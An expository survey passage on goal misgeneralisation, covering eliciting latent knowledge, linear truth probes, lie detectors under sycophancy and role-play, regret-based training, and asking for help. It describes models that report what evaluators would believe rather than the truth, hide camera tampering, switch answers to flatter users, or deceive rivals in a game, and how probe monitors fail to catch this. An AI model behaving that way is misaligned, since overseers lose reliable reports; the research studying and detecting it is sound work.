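In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers used a model's later answers to infer which concept it had extended. They can also look for a concept inside a model, and have tried this with the concept of truth in many settings. If some part of a language model's internal state separated true statements from false ones in every setting, developers could use it to check whether the model represents its own answer as true. To find that part, they need examples that people have labelled true or false. On any statement people can check, "true" and "what a careful person would believe" get the same label. The two can differ on statements people can't check, where developers would most like to know what the model represents as true.

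### Two ways to answer a question

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show if people follow a certain plan. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever really happens. The model may represent the tampering internally, because that helps it predict the footage, but people who see only the footage won't know about it. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering.

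*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises two ways a model trained to answer questions could do so. It could be a direct translator, which reports what the model represents internally, or a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would infer from the limited evidence available.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are safe | People are safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
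| People are hurt | People are hurt | "Hurt" | "Hurt" |
| People are hurt | People are safe | "Hurt" | "Safe" |

People can label the first two rows correctly, and both kinds of answer fit those labels. If they label the third row from the footage, they will label it "safe" and reward the simulator.

### What the impossibility result rules out

Friedl and colleagues apply their lemma on goal-environment ambiguity, discussed earlier, to this problem. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. They prove that, for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty.

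An evaluator can only reward answers it believes to be correct. Suppose a code reviewer always approves programs whose flaw lies in a borrowed library. An agent that has learned that the reviewer does this gets the reward for calling such a program correct and loses it for reporting the flaw. An agent is "robustly capable" if its policy earns the most reward possible under every distribution. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

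Even if training uses only programs the reviewer judges correctly, the main theorem shows that it may produce an agent that simulates the reviewer instead of an honest one. This can happen if the reviewer would make mistakes outside training and the training method does not favour one agent over another when both do equally well in training.

Like the lemma, the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how likely failure is. It wouldn't apply to a method that favoured honest agents over simulators, either through its inductive bias or by using information about the agent's internals. It also wouldn't apply if the evaluator never made mistakes under any distribution, but nobody has such an evaluator.

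Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, whereas the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers the mapping between a model's picture of the world and a human's to be the core difficulty. The result on learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing relevant to its reward except through the reward itself.

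### Finding a direction for truth

Researchers usually look for truth inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. For a statement with activations *h*, a linear probe computes

probability that the statement is true = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)),

where the weights *w* define a direction in the model's internal space. Training changes only *w* and leaves the model as it is. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, used the 4,096 activations at a statement's final full stop and trained a probe on 1,116 statements about cities.

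A linear probe that uses more activations than it has training statements can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its results on other statements are informative. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one.

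In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked that the information their probes used comes from the model. On new statements about animals, the probes scored 1.0 with the trained model Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.50 to 0.58 with the same model given random parameters.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an early method that used no human labels. It turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and looked for a direction that gave one statement a high probability and the other a low one, with the two adding up to 1. Truth meets these conditions, but Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that so does any other concept that reverses when the answer changes from yes to no. They also showed that when a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the method could find that opinion instead of the truth. Removing the labels therefore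 doesn't remove the ambiguity, because "what a careful person would believe" also meets the conditions.

### Negated statements

Supervised probes had a similar problem with the word "not". Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some early probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained such failures by describing a statement's activations as

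*h* = *μ* + *τt*G + *τpt*P.

Here *μ* is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction *t*G represents truth in general. The direction *t*P represents *τp*, which is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". For statements about cities, *τp* depends only on whether the city is in the country named.

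If all the training statements are ordinary ones, *p* is always 1 and the two concepts coincide. "Not" plays the same role as the yellow pixel in the cat and dog example. A probe that follows the average difference between true and false statements will point along *t*G + *t*P. On a negated statement, the part of its score that depends on truth is then

(*t*G + *t*P)·*τ*(*t*G − *t*P) = *τ*(|*t*G|² − |*t*P|²).

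The probe ranks negated statements correctly if *t*G is longer than *t*P, and the wrong way round if it is shorter.

The measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this well. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *t*P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and *t*G for about 10 per cent. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on ordinary statements were nearly perfect on other ordinary statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The two shares were about equal at layer 12. By the middle layers, *t*G accounted for more of the variation than *t*P, and the probes also worked on negated statements.

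In experiments by Bao and colleagues, probes generalised better in larger and newer models. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes beat chance on no topic in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version, though a probe can beat chance and still make many errors. They probed each model at a single layer, layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so some failures may come from the choice of layer.

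### New topics, languages and harder statements

Some probes for truth transfer well between topics. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes' accuracy of 97 per cent with the 49 per cent of a classifier that saw only the wording of the same statements. Shared phrases therefore can't explain the transfer.

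Other tests found much less transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports widespread failures when probes trained on one task were tested on others. It also found that sparse probes for different tasks used almost entirely different activations. This second finding is weaker evidence against a shared representation of truth than it seems, because a concept can be spread over many activations and two sparse probes may use different ones. More varied training data seems to help. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than probes trained only on the locations of cities.

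Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model can have both general and specialised directions for truth. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in a work of fiction, or as moral judgements. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. They also compared the probes' directions using a similarity measure that gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle between directions. But calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind of statement, so it can't replace testing whether an existing probe works on them.

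Translation is another test because it changes a claim's wording but not its truth. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses 1,500 claims, such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming". It takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it also judges correctly in another language. A model may misjudge translated claims even though its activations correctly separate the true ones from the false ones. This gap between what a probe reads from the activations and what the model answers can be larger in the other language than in English, so the paper tries to correct the excess.

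Probes also transfer poorly to statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The higher score shows that the model had worked out at least some of the answers. Even probes trained on sums with three operations did poorly on such sums, so the model may not have represented whether they were correct at all. These tests used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

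A truth direction can still work after fine-tuning. *Social Priors* (2026) extracted one from Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish words, along with their negations, and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models. The AUROC on new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. But with the threshold set for 1 per cent false positives, the median true positive rate was only 50 per cent, which is low for a monitor.

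### Flattery and role-play

Developers mostly want such probes to detect when a model outputs something it represents as false. Ying and colleagues tested this with science questions from a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected these lies little better than chance, although a probe trained directly on the lies did well. The probes transferred better before the model's chat training (for the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.74 before and 0.62 after), so chat training may have caused the model to represent flattery differently from other falsehoods.

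A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on each of them. This shows that a shared direction exists for the kinds of truth and lying in the training set, but not that it will work for a new kind.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the concepts that earlier probes had picked up in place of truth. They asked three models factual questions, first as ordinary assistants and then as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

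| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Only the false answer follows an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

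In the first column of figures, a probe could succeed just by detecting the character's prompt, since only false answers follow it. When both answers were placed after that prompt to remove this clue, two of the probes fell below chance. The last column comes from questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes ranked most such pairs the wrong way round, which suggests that they had largely learned whether an answer follows its instructions.

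Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on data they designed to separate truth from compliance, so its perfect score did not surprise them. Its success with the characters is better evidence, although the prompt calls for the false answer in both that test and the training data. They expect more confounding concepts to turn up. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for particular confounders but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

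A probe's failure can also make it look as if the model has lost track of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a game in which the model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally but reverse it for a rival. The secret bit and the answer the game calls for are therefore always the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on allies gets identical labels for both. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit, while a probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations.

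The prompt states the secret bit, so the second probe may just have read a stored copy of it, and it had about twice as many training examples. But Jayabahu also compared two probes trained on trials with allies, in which the same Llama model was given slightly different instructions. Both probes were perfect on further trials with allies, but on the same trials with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Perfect accuracy where the concepts coincide therefore did not show which concept a probe would follow.

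### Which rivals the tests exclude

When a probe works in a new setting, that is evidence that it isn't tracking a concept that would have failed there. A probe that works on negated statements is detecting more than whether a city and a country belong together, and one that ranks "(13)" above "[11]" is detecting more than compliance. There is now good evidence that large models have directions that track something much broader than the topic or wording of the statements used to train the probes.

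Truth probes might also be tracking what a careful person would believe, which is harder to rule out because careful people wrote or checked the labels in nearly all of these tests. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It trained a probe to separate false statements that people in a past era believed from false statements that those people would also have rejected. This probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so truth probes don't simply detect whether somebody has believed a statement. But a careful person today would reject both kinds of statement, so the result doesn't separate truth from present-day belief. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

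It isn't obvious whether training should make truth or what people believe easier to find in a language model. Predicting what people write requires a good sense of what they believe, including their mistakes, while predicting the output of a program or the result of a measurement requires the facts. A model could well represent both, and a probe trained on statements that people can check might follow either one or a mixture. Finding the same direction in several models would not show which of these the probe follows, since the models learned from much the same human writing.

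A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe has found. When Ying and colleagues added directions to a smaller model's internal state, most of the specialised directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, but the general one made it favour them slightly less. They suggest that a probe may combine several specialised directions into a general one that the model itself doesn't use. Such a probe could still be useful for monitoring, but it would depend on the specialised directions continuing to agree.

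## Detecting and reducing the ambiguity before use

The probe trained on both allies and rivals found the secret bit because its training included cases where the two concepts gave different labels. Developers can do the same for a whole system by training it on cases where the intended goal and a proxy call for different actions. If they can't label such cases in advance, they can have the system learn several concepts and ask a person which one is meant, or have it ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

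### Training on cases where the goals part

CoinRun agents ran past the coin much less often when 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves, for scores between 0 and 1, that smaller shares may not be enough. Suppose a share *α* of the training levels separate the proxy goal from the intended goal, and on all other levels whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 point on each separating level and nothing elsewhere, so its average score is at most *α* below the best possible. If training stops once a policy is within *ε* of the best, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, training may end with a policy that pursues the proxy.

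The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. A second program, the adversary, searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse in a maze always goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary picks those levels often, even if they were rare to begin with. Choosing levels by low score would not work as well. If walls seal off the cheese, every agent scores zero and the regret is zero, but an adversary looking for low scores could keep picking that maze, and the mouse would learn nothing.

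When the agent can see the whole level, some policy has no regret on any level. If this training uses a perfect adversary and produces a policy within *ε* of that ideal, the policy has at most *ε* regret on the levels the adversary picks, and so at most *ε* on any other mix of levels the adversary could have picked.

In three games, the researchers compared regret-based training with ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

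| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the first game, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest method worked in all three games at every share above zero. But it calculated the best possible score on each level exactly, which is feasible only in simple games. The practical substitute is the highest score the agent has reached on that level. In keys and chests, the separating levels have few chests, so agents rarely got a high score on them by luck, and the substitute underestimated the regret on those levels. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training.

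If no training level separates the goals, the adversary has nothing to find unless it can create such levels. One version did this by editing existing levels, and its agents learned the intended goal even when none of the original levels separated the goals.

An advantage of this method is that developers don't have to know what the proxy is. But they need a reward that is correct on the separating levels, which are the unusual cases where a reward function is most likely to be wrong. In a maze, the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the adversary may lead the agent to the cases that people judge least accurately.

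### Learning rival hypotheses and asking which is meant

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled examples from the new setting but few or no labelled ones. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The network has two output heads, and both must label the training photographs correctly. Training also pushes their answers on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. One head can then learn to classify by animal and the other by background. A person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and the developers keep the head that did better.

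Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because one head could reverse the other's answer on every new photograph while still using the same feature.

One test used photographs of water birds and land birds, with training data in which the background always matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4 per cent with the method and 34.8 per cent with an ordinary pair of networks. With four labelled examples from the new setting, the method did better than two rival methods did with 128. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. A tool that highlights the parts of an image a network relies on showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person could choose between them without labelling anything new.

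In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared the independence method with one by Pagliardini and colleagues that trains a second network to disagree with the first as much as possible. They found that success depends heavily on which unlabelled images the developers have.

| Unlabelled photographs | Animal rule and background rule | Method suited to finding the animal rule |
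|---|---|---|
| Cows on sand, camels on grass | Always disagree | Disagreement |
| All four combinations equally often | Agree half the time | Independence |
| Cows on grass, camels on sand | Always agree | Neither |

In tests on images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix moved away from the one that suited the method. A developer without labels may not know the mix in the photographs.

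The choice of network also matters. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. In a further experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones. With one unlabelled set, a simple network reached 89.2 per cent and ResNet-18 reached 56.7. With another, the simple network reached 55.4 and ResNet-18 reached 77.0. The two networks had learned different shortcuts first, and the disagreement method works well only if the first shortcut a network learns is usually wrong on the unlabelled images.

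Learning more hypotheses did not help in practice, and variety alone can't be enough. Suppose there are four unlabelled photographs, all of cows. Six hypotheses each call a different pair of them cows, and a seventh calls none of them cows. These hypotheses are very varied, since no two agree on more than half the photographs, but none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues prove that similar sets exist for larger collections, with almost twice as many hypotheses as photographs. The method therefore still relies on the network's inductive bias to make the intended concept one of the first few it finds.

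Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in a random place. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. The agent could then show a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person could choose the right one. The researchers trained the agent for another 100,000 steps on the chosen candidate and tested it on 50,000 new levels.

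| Agent | Levels where it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5 |
| Ordinary training | 59.1 |
| Trained on the average of both candidates | 65.4 |
| Trained on the candidate a person chose | 71.7 |

A single human choice between two pictures thus made a clear difference. The third agent improved even without a human choice, because it tried to satisfy both candidates. But the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, is too strong for an agent that missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on such levels, so it is unclear how many misses occurred because the levels were hard. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result difficult for others to check.

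### Noticing unfamiliar cases and asking for help

Developers may have no examples of the new setting, labelled or not. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. One day there is a vase in the way. The training data fit goals under which breaking the vase is bad, good or unimportant. Plaut thinks developers can't foresee every such case, so the robot should detect that the situation is unfamiliar and ask for help, or do something safe until help arrives.

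*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that could ask a mentor for help in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The ordinary agent first asked for help whenever it was unsure of its next move, for instance when even its most likely action had a low probability. This improved its score, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already gone past the coin. The researchers then had it ask when the screen looked unusual to an anomaly detector trained on normal training screens. This worked better than asking when unsure, but no better than asking at random moments.

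Plaut reports later experiments in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level after the first request. Neither anomaly detectors nor an ensemble method beat deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the mentor. The two best methods were the original test, which called the mentor when the most likely action had a low probability, and calling at random with the same small probability at every step.

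The second method works because an agent that is failing usually takes longer. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of asking at each step, the chance that it has asked is 18 per cent after 20 steps and 87 per cent after 200. An agent that has missed the coin keeps jumping at the wall, so it will probably ask eventually. Plaut points out that this helps only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, the request would come too late. He describes the gains from all the methods as moderate at best.

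The detectors did badly because they measured how unusual a screen was, not whether the two goals called for different actions. The coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background and the monsters.

| Screen | Both goals call for the same moves | The goals call for different moves |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | Usual scenery, coin at the end | Usual scenery, coin halfway along |
| Looks strange | New scenery, coin at the end | New scenery, coin halfway along |

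The agent needs help in the cases in the right-hand column, but a novelty detector makes it ask for help in those in the bottom row. Measures of distance between distributions have the same weakness when they count irrelevant differences as well as relevant ones.

A detector that reads the agent's internal state may also fail because that state leaves out the feature that matters. Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide when to ask, using levels where the coin had been moved. The program that saw the screen asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that saw only the agent's internal state asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers infer that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. The maze network that often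 went to the corner did track the cheese, so not every agent of this kind has this problem.

Detectors also have trouble outside games. *SABRE* (2026) found that no fixed detector of unfamiliar images stayed reliable when the type of image changed, and that the leading one fell below chance where it had been strongest. It proposes choosing and reweighting detectors for each setting, which requires a small labelled sample from that setting. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent robots can often handle a brief unfamiliar input, so its method looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row. It combines this with a measure of how uncertain the robot is about its next action.

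Language models can be told in the prompt to be cautious. Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved using software tools, and added a prompt that said when to quit, such as when the model couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, scored by another language model, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. They didn't test a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. A model that has learned the wrong goal may also fail to detect any risk in pursuing it.

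### What a guarantee for asking assumes

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study irreparable mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. If *μ*ₜ is the chance of avoiding such a mistake at step *t*, the agent tries to maximise the product *μ*₁*μ*₂…*μ*ₜ, which is its chance of getting through all the steps so far. Small risks compound quickly, so an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. An agent that learns purely by trial and error can't do well here, because it finds out which actions are disastrous by taking them.

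The agent can instead ask a mentor what to do. The key assumption is that if the mentor's action is safe in one case, it is probably safe in similar cases. Plaut describes a theorem based on this assumption and some standard ones from learning theory. It gives an algorithm whose average shortfall from the mentor's performance shrinks towards zero, while it asks for help less and less often.

This result is useful, but its main assumption is about projectability. The agent has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut concedes is unrealistic, and situations it rates as similar must also be alike in which actions are safe. By most measures, a worktop with a vase on it is very similar to the same worktop without one. If the robot's measure also rates them as very similar, the robot won't ask and will sweep its arm across the worktop as it always has.

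Asking also takes up people's time. One supervisor can look after many agents only if they seldom ask, and may not answer before an agent has to act. Plaut replies that nobody should use agents in high-stakes work without some supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to use them unsupervised, so he also studies agents that fall back on a safe default when no help is available. He acknowledges that an agent with a wrong goal would probably have a reason not to ask. He intends the method for training, where developers would make the agent uncertain about its objective so that it gains by asking.

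### When no answer exists yet

In CoinRun, the person choosing between the two pictures knew that the designers wanted the coin. Armstrong and colleagues see that experiment as a first step towards concept extrapolation, which means safely extending the concepts a system has learned from its training environment to new ones. They also use Armstrong's term "model splintering" for what happens when conditions change so much that definitions stop working.

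Some of their examples have an obvious answer. A driverless car trained on pictures of pedestrians may fail to treat someone who crosses the road away from a crossing as a pedestrian. Plaut mentions that American investigators found that this contributed to a real collision. Everyone agrees that the person was a pedestrian, so developers can correct the car with more varied data. The answer is less clear in their example of a language model that explains how to start a car without a key. As with InstructGPT's advice on stealing, someone has to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness should take priority.

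Sometimes nobody has settled the answer yet, as with the first ventilator patients. Until the 1980s, the woman who gave birth to a child was always the woman whose egg it came from, and "mother" covered both. Egg donation and surrogacy separated the two, and courts and legislatures in different places have disagreed about who the legal mother is. A new theory can have the same effect as a new technology. Physicists used to assume that two distant events either happened at the same time or didn't, but in relativity that depends on how the observer is moving. A method that learns rival hypotheses could usefully show that "gave birth" and "provided the egg" both fit the old cases, but people would still have to decide which should count.

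Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that advanced AI systems will have to deal with many cases like this. Philosophers often test a definition of, say, knowledge against strange examples, and revise the definition or their judgements until the two agree. Carlsmith compares the familiar judgements to training data and the strange examples to out-of-distribution cases. A system that is supposed to be honest, helpful and harmless will meet situations that no person has been in, and will have to extend those concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. He expects very capable systems to be able to do this, so he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

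He calls this philosophy "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to do it. He gives the example of using pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice may not settle whether this is acceptable, and different ways of refining the same values could lead to different answers. People can still care that their values are refined in their own way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

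Manipulation is the case that concerns him most. People have only a rough idea of which kinds of influence are manipulative, and an AI that could predict how they would react to every sentence would constantly have to judge whether its own influence counted. It could not always ask them, because some situations might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. Asking might not settle the question either, because if the AI knows that one wording will get a yes and another a no, its choice of wording decides the answer.

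Carlsmith argues that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that people don't want an AI to kill them or lie about its motives. Doubtful cases are often less important. It may be unclear whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but such a pattern may also lack most of what makes people value life. An AI that tries to be honest, but not as honest as possible, is also less likely to apply the concept in strange ways. He would therefore first build systems that avoid the plain dangers, then use them to help with the harder questions. Manipulation has to be dealt with earlier, because those systems could already manipulate the people they were helping.

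When several extensions are equally good, an AI's choice between them plausibly doesn't matter for the pattern in the simulation, but it seems more likely to matter for motherhood, where each answer gives a child to a different woman. When people disagree even after reflection, "what people would endorse" has no definite meaning until someone says which people. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the question of whom an AI should be aligned to. He takes no position on either question, so he describes a skill an AI would need without saying whose judgement it should follow.

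Training the disposition is also difficult because people can mark an AI's philosophical reasoning only in cases they can follow. In those cases, as with the direct translator and the human simulator, an AI that extends concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection may get the same marks as one that says whatever its markers find convincing. Carlsmith suggests collecting good examples of people applying a principle to a new case, studying how models behave when they have a chance to reflect, and using tools that reveal how a model reached its answer. He also thinks that ethics may be harder to evaluate than other subjects where experiments are scarce. Researchers can score a forecast once its date has passed, but no later event will show whether the verdict on the pigs was right.
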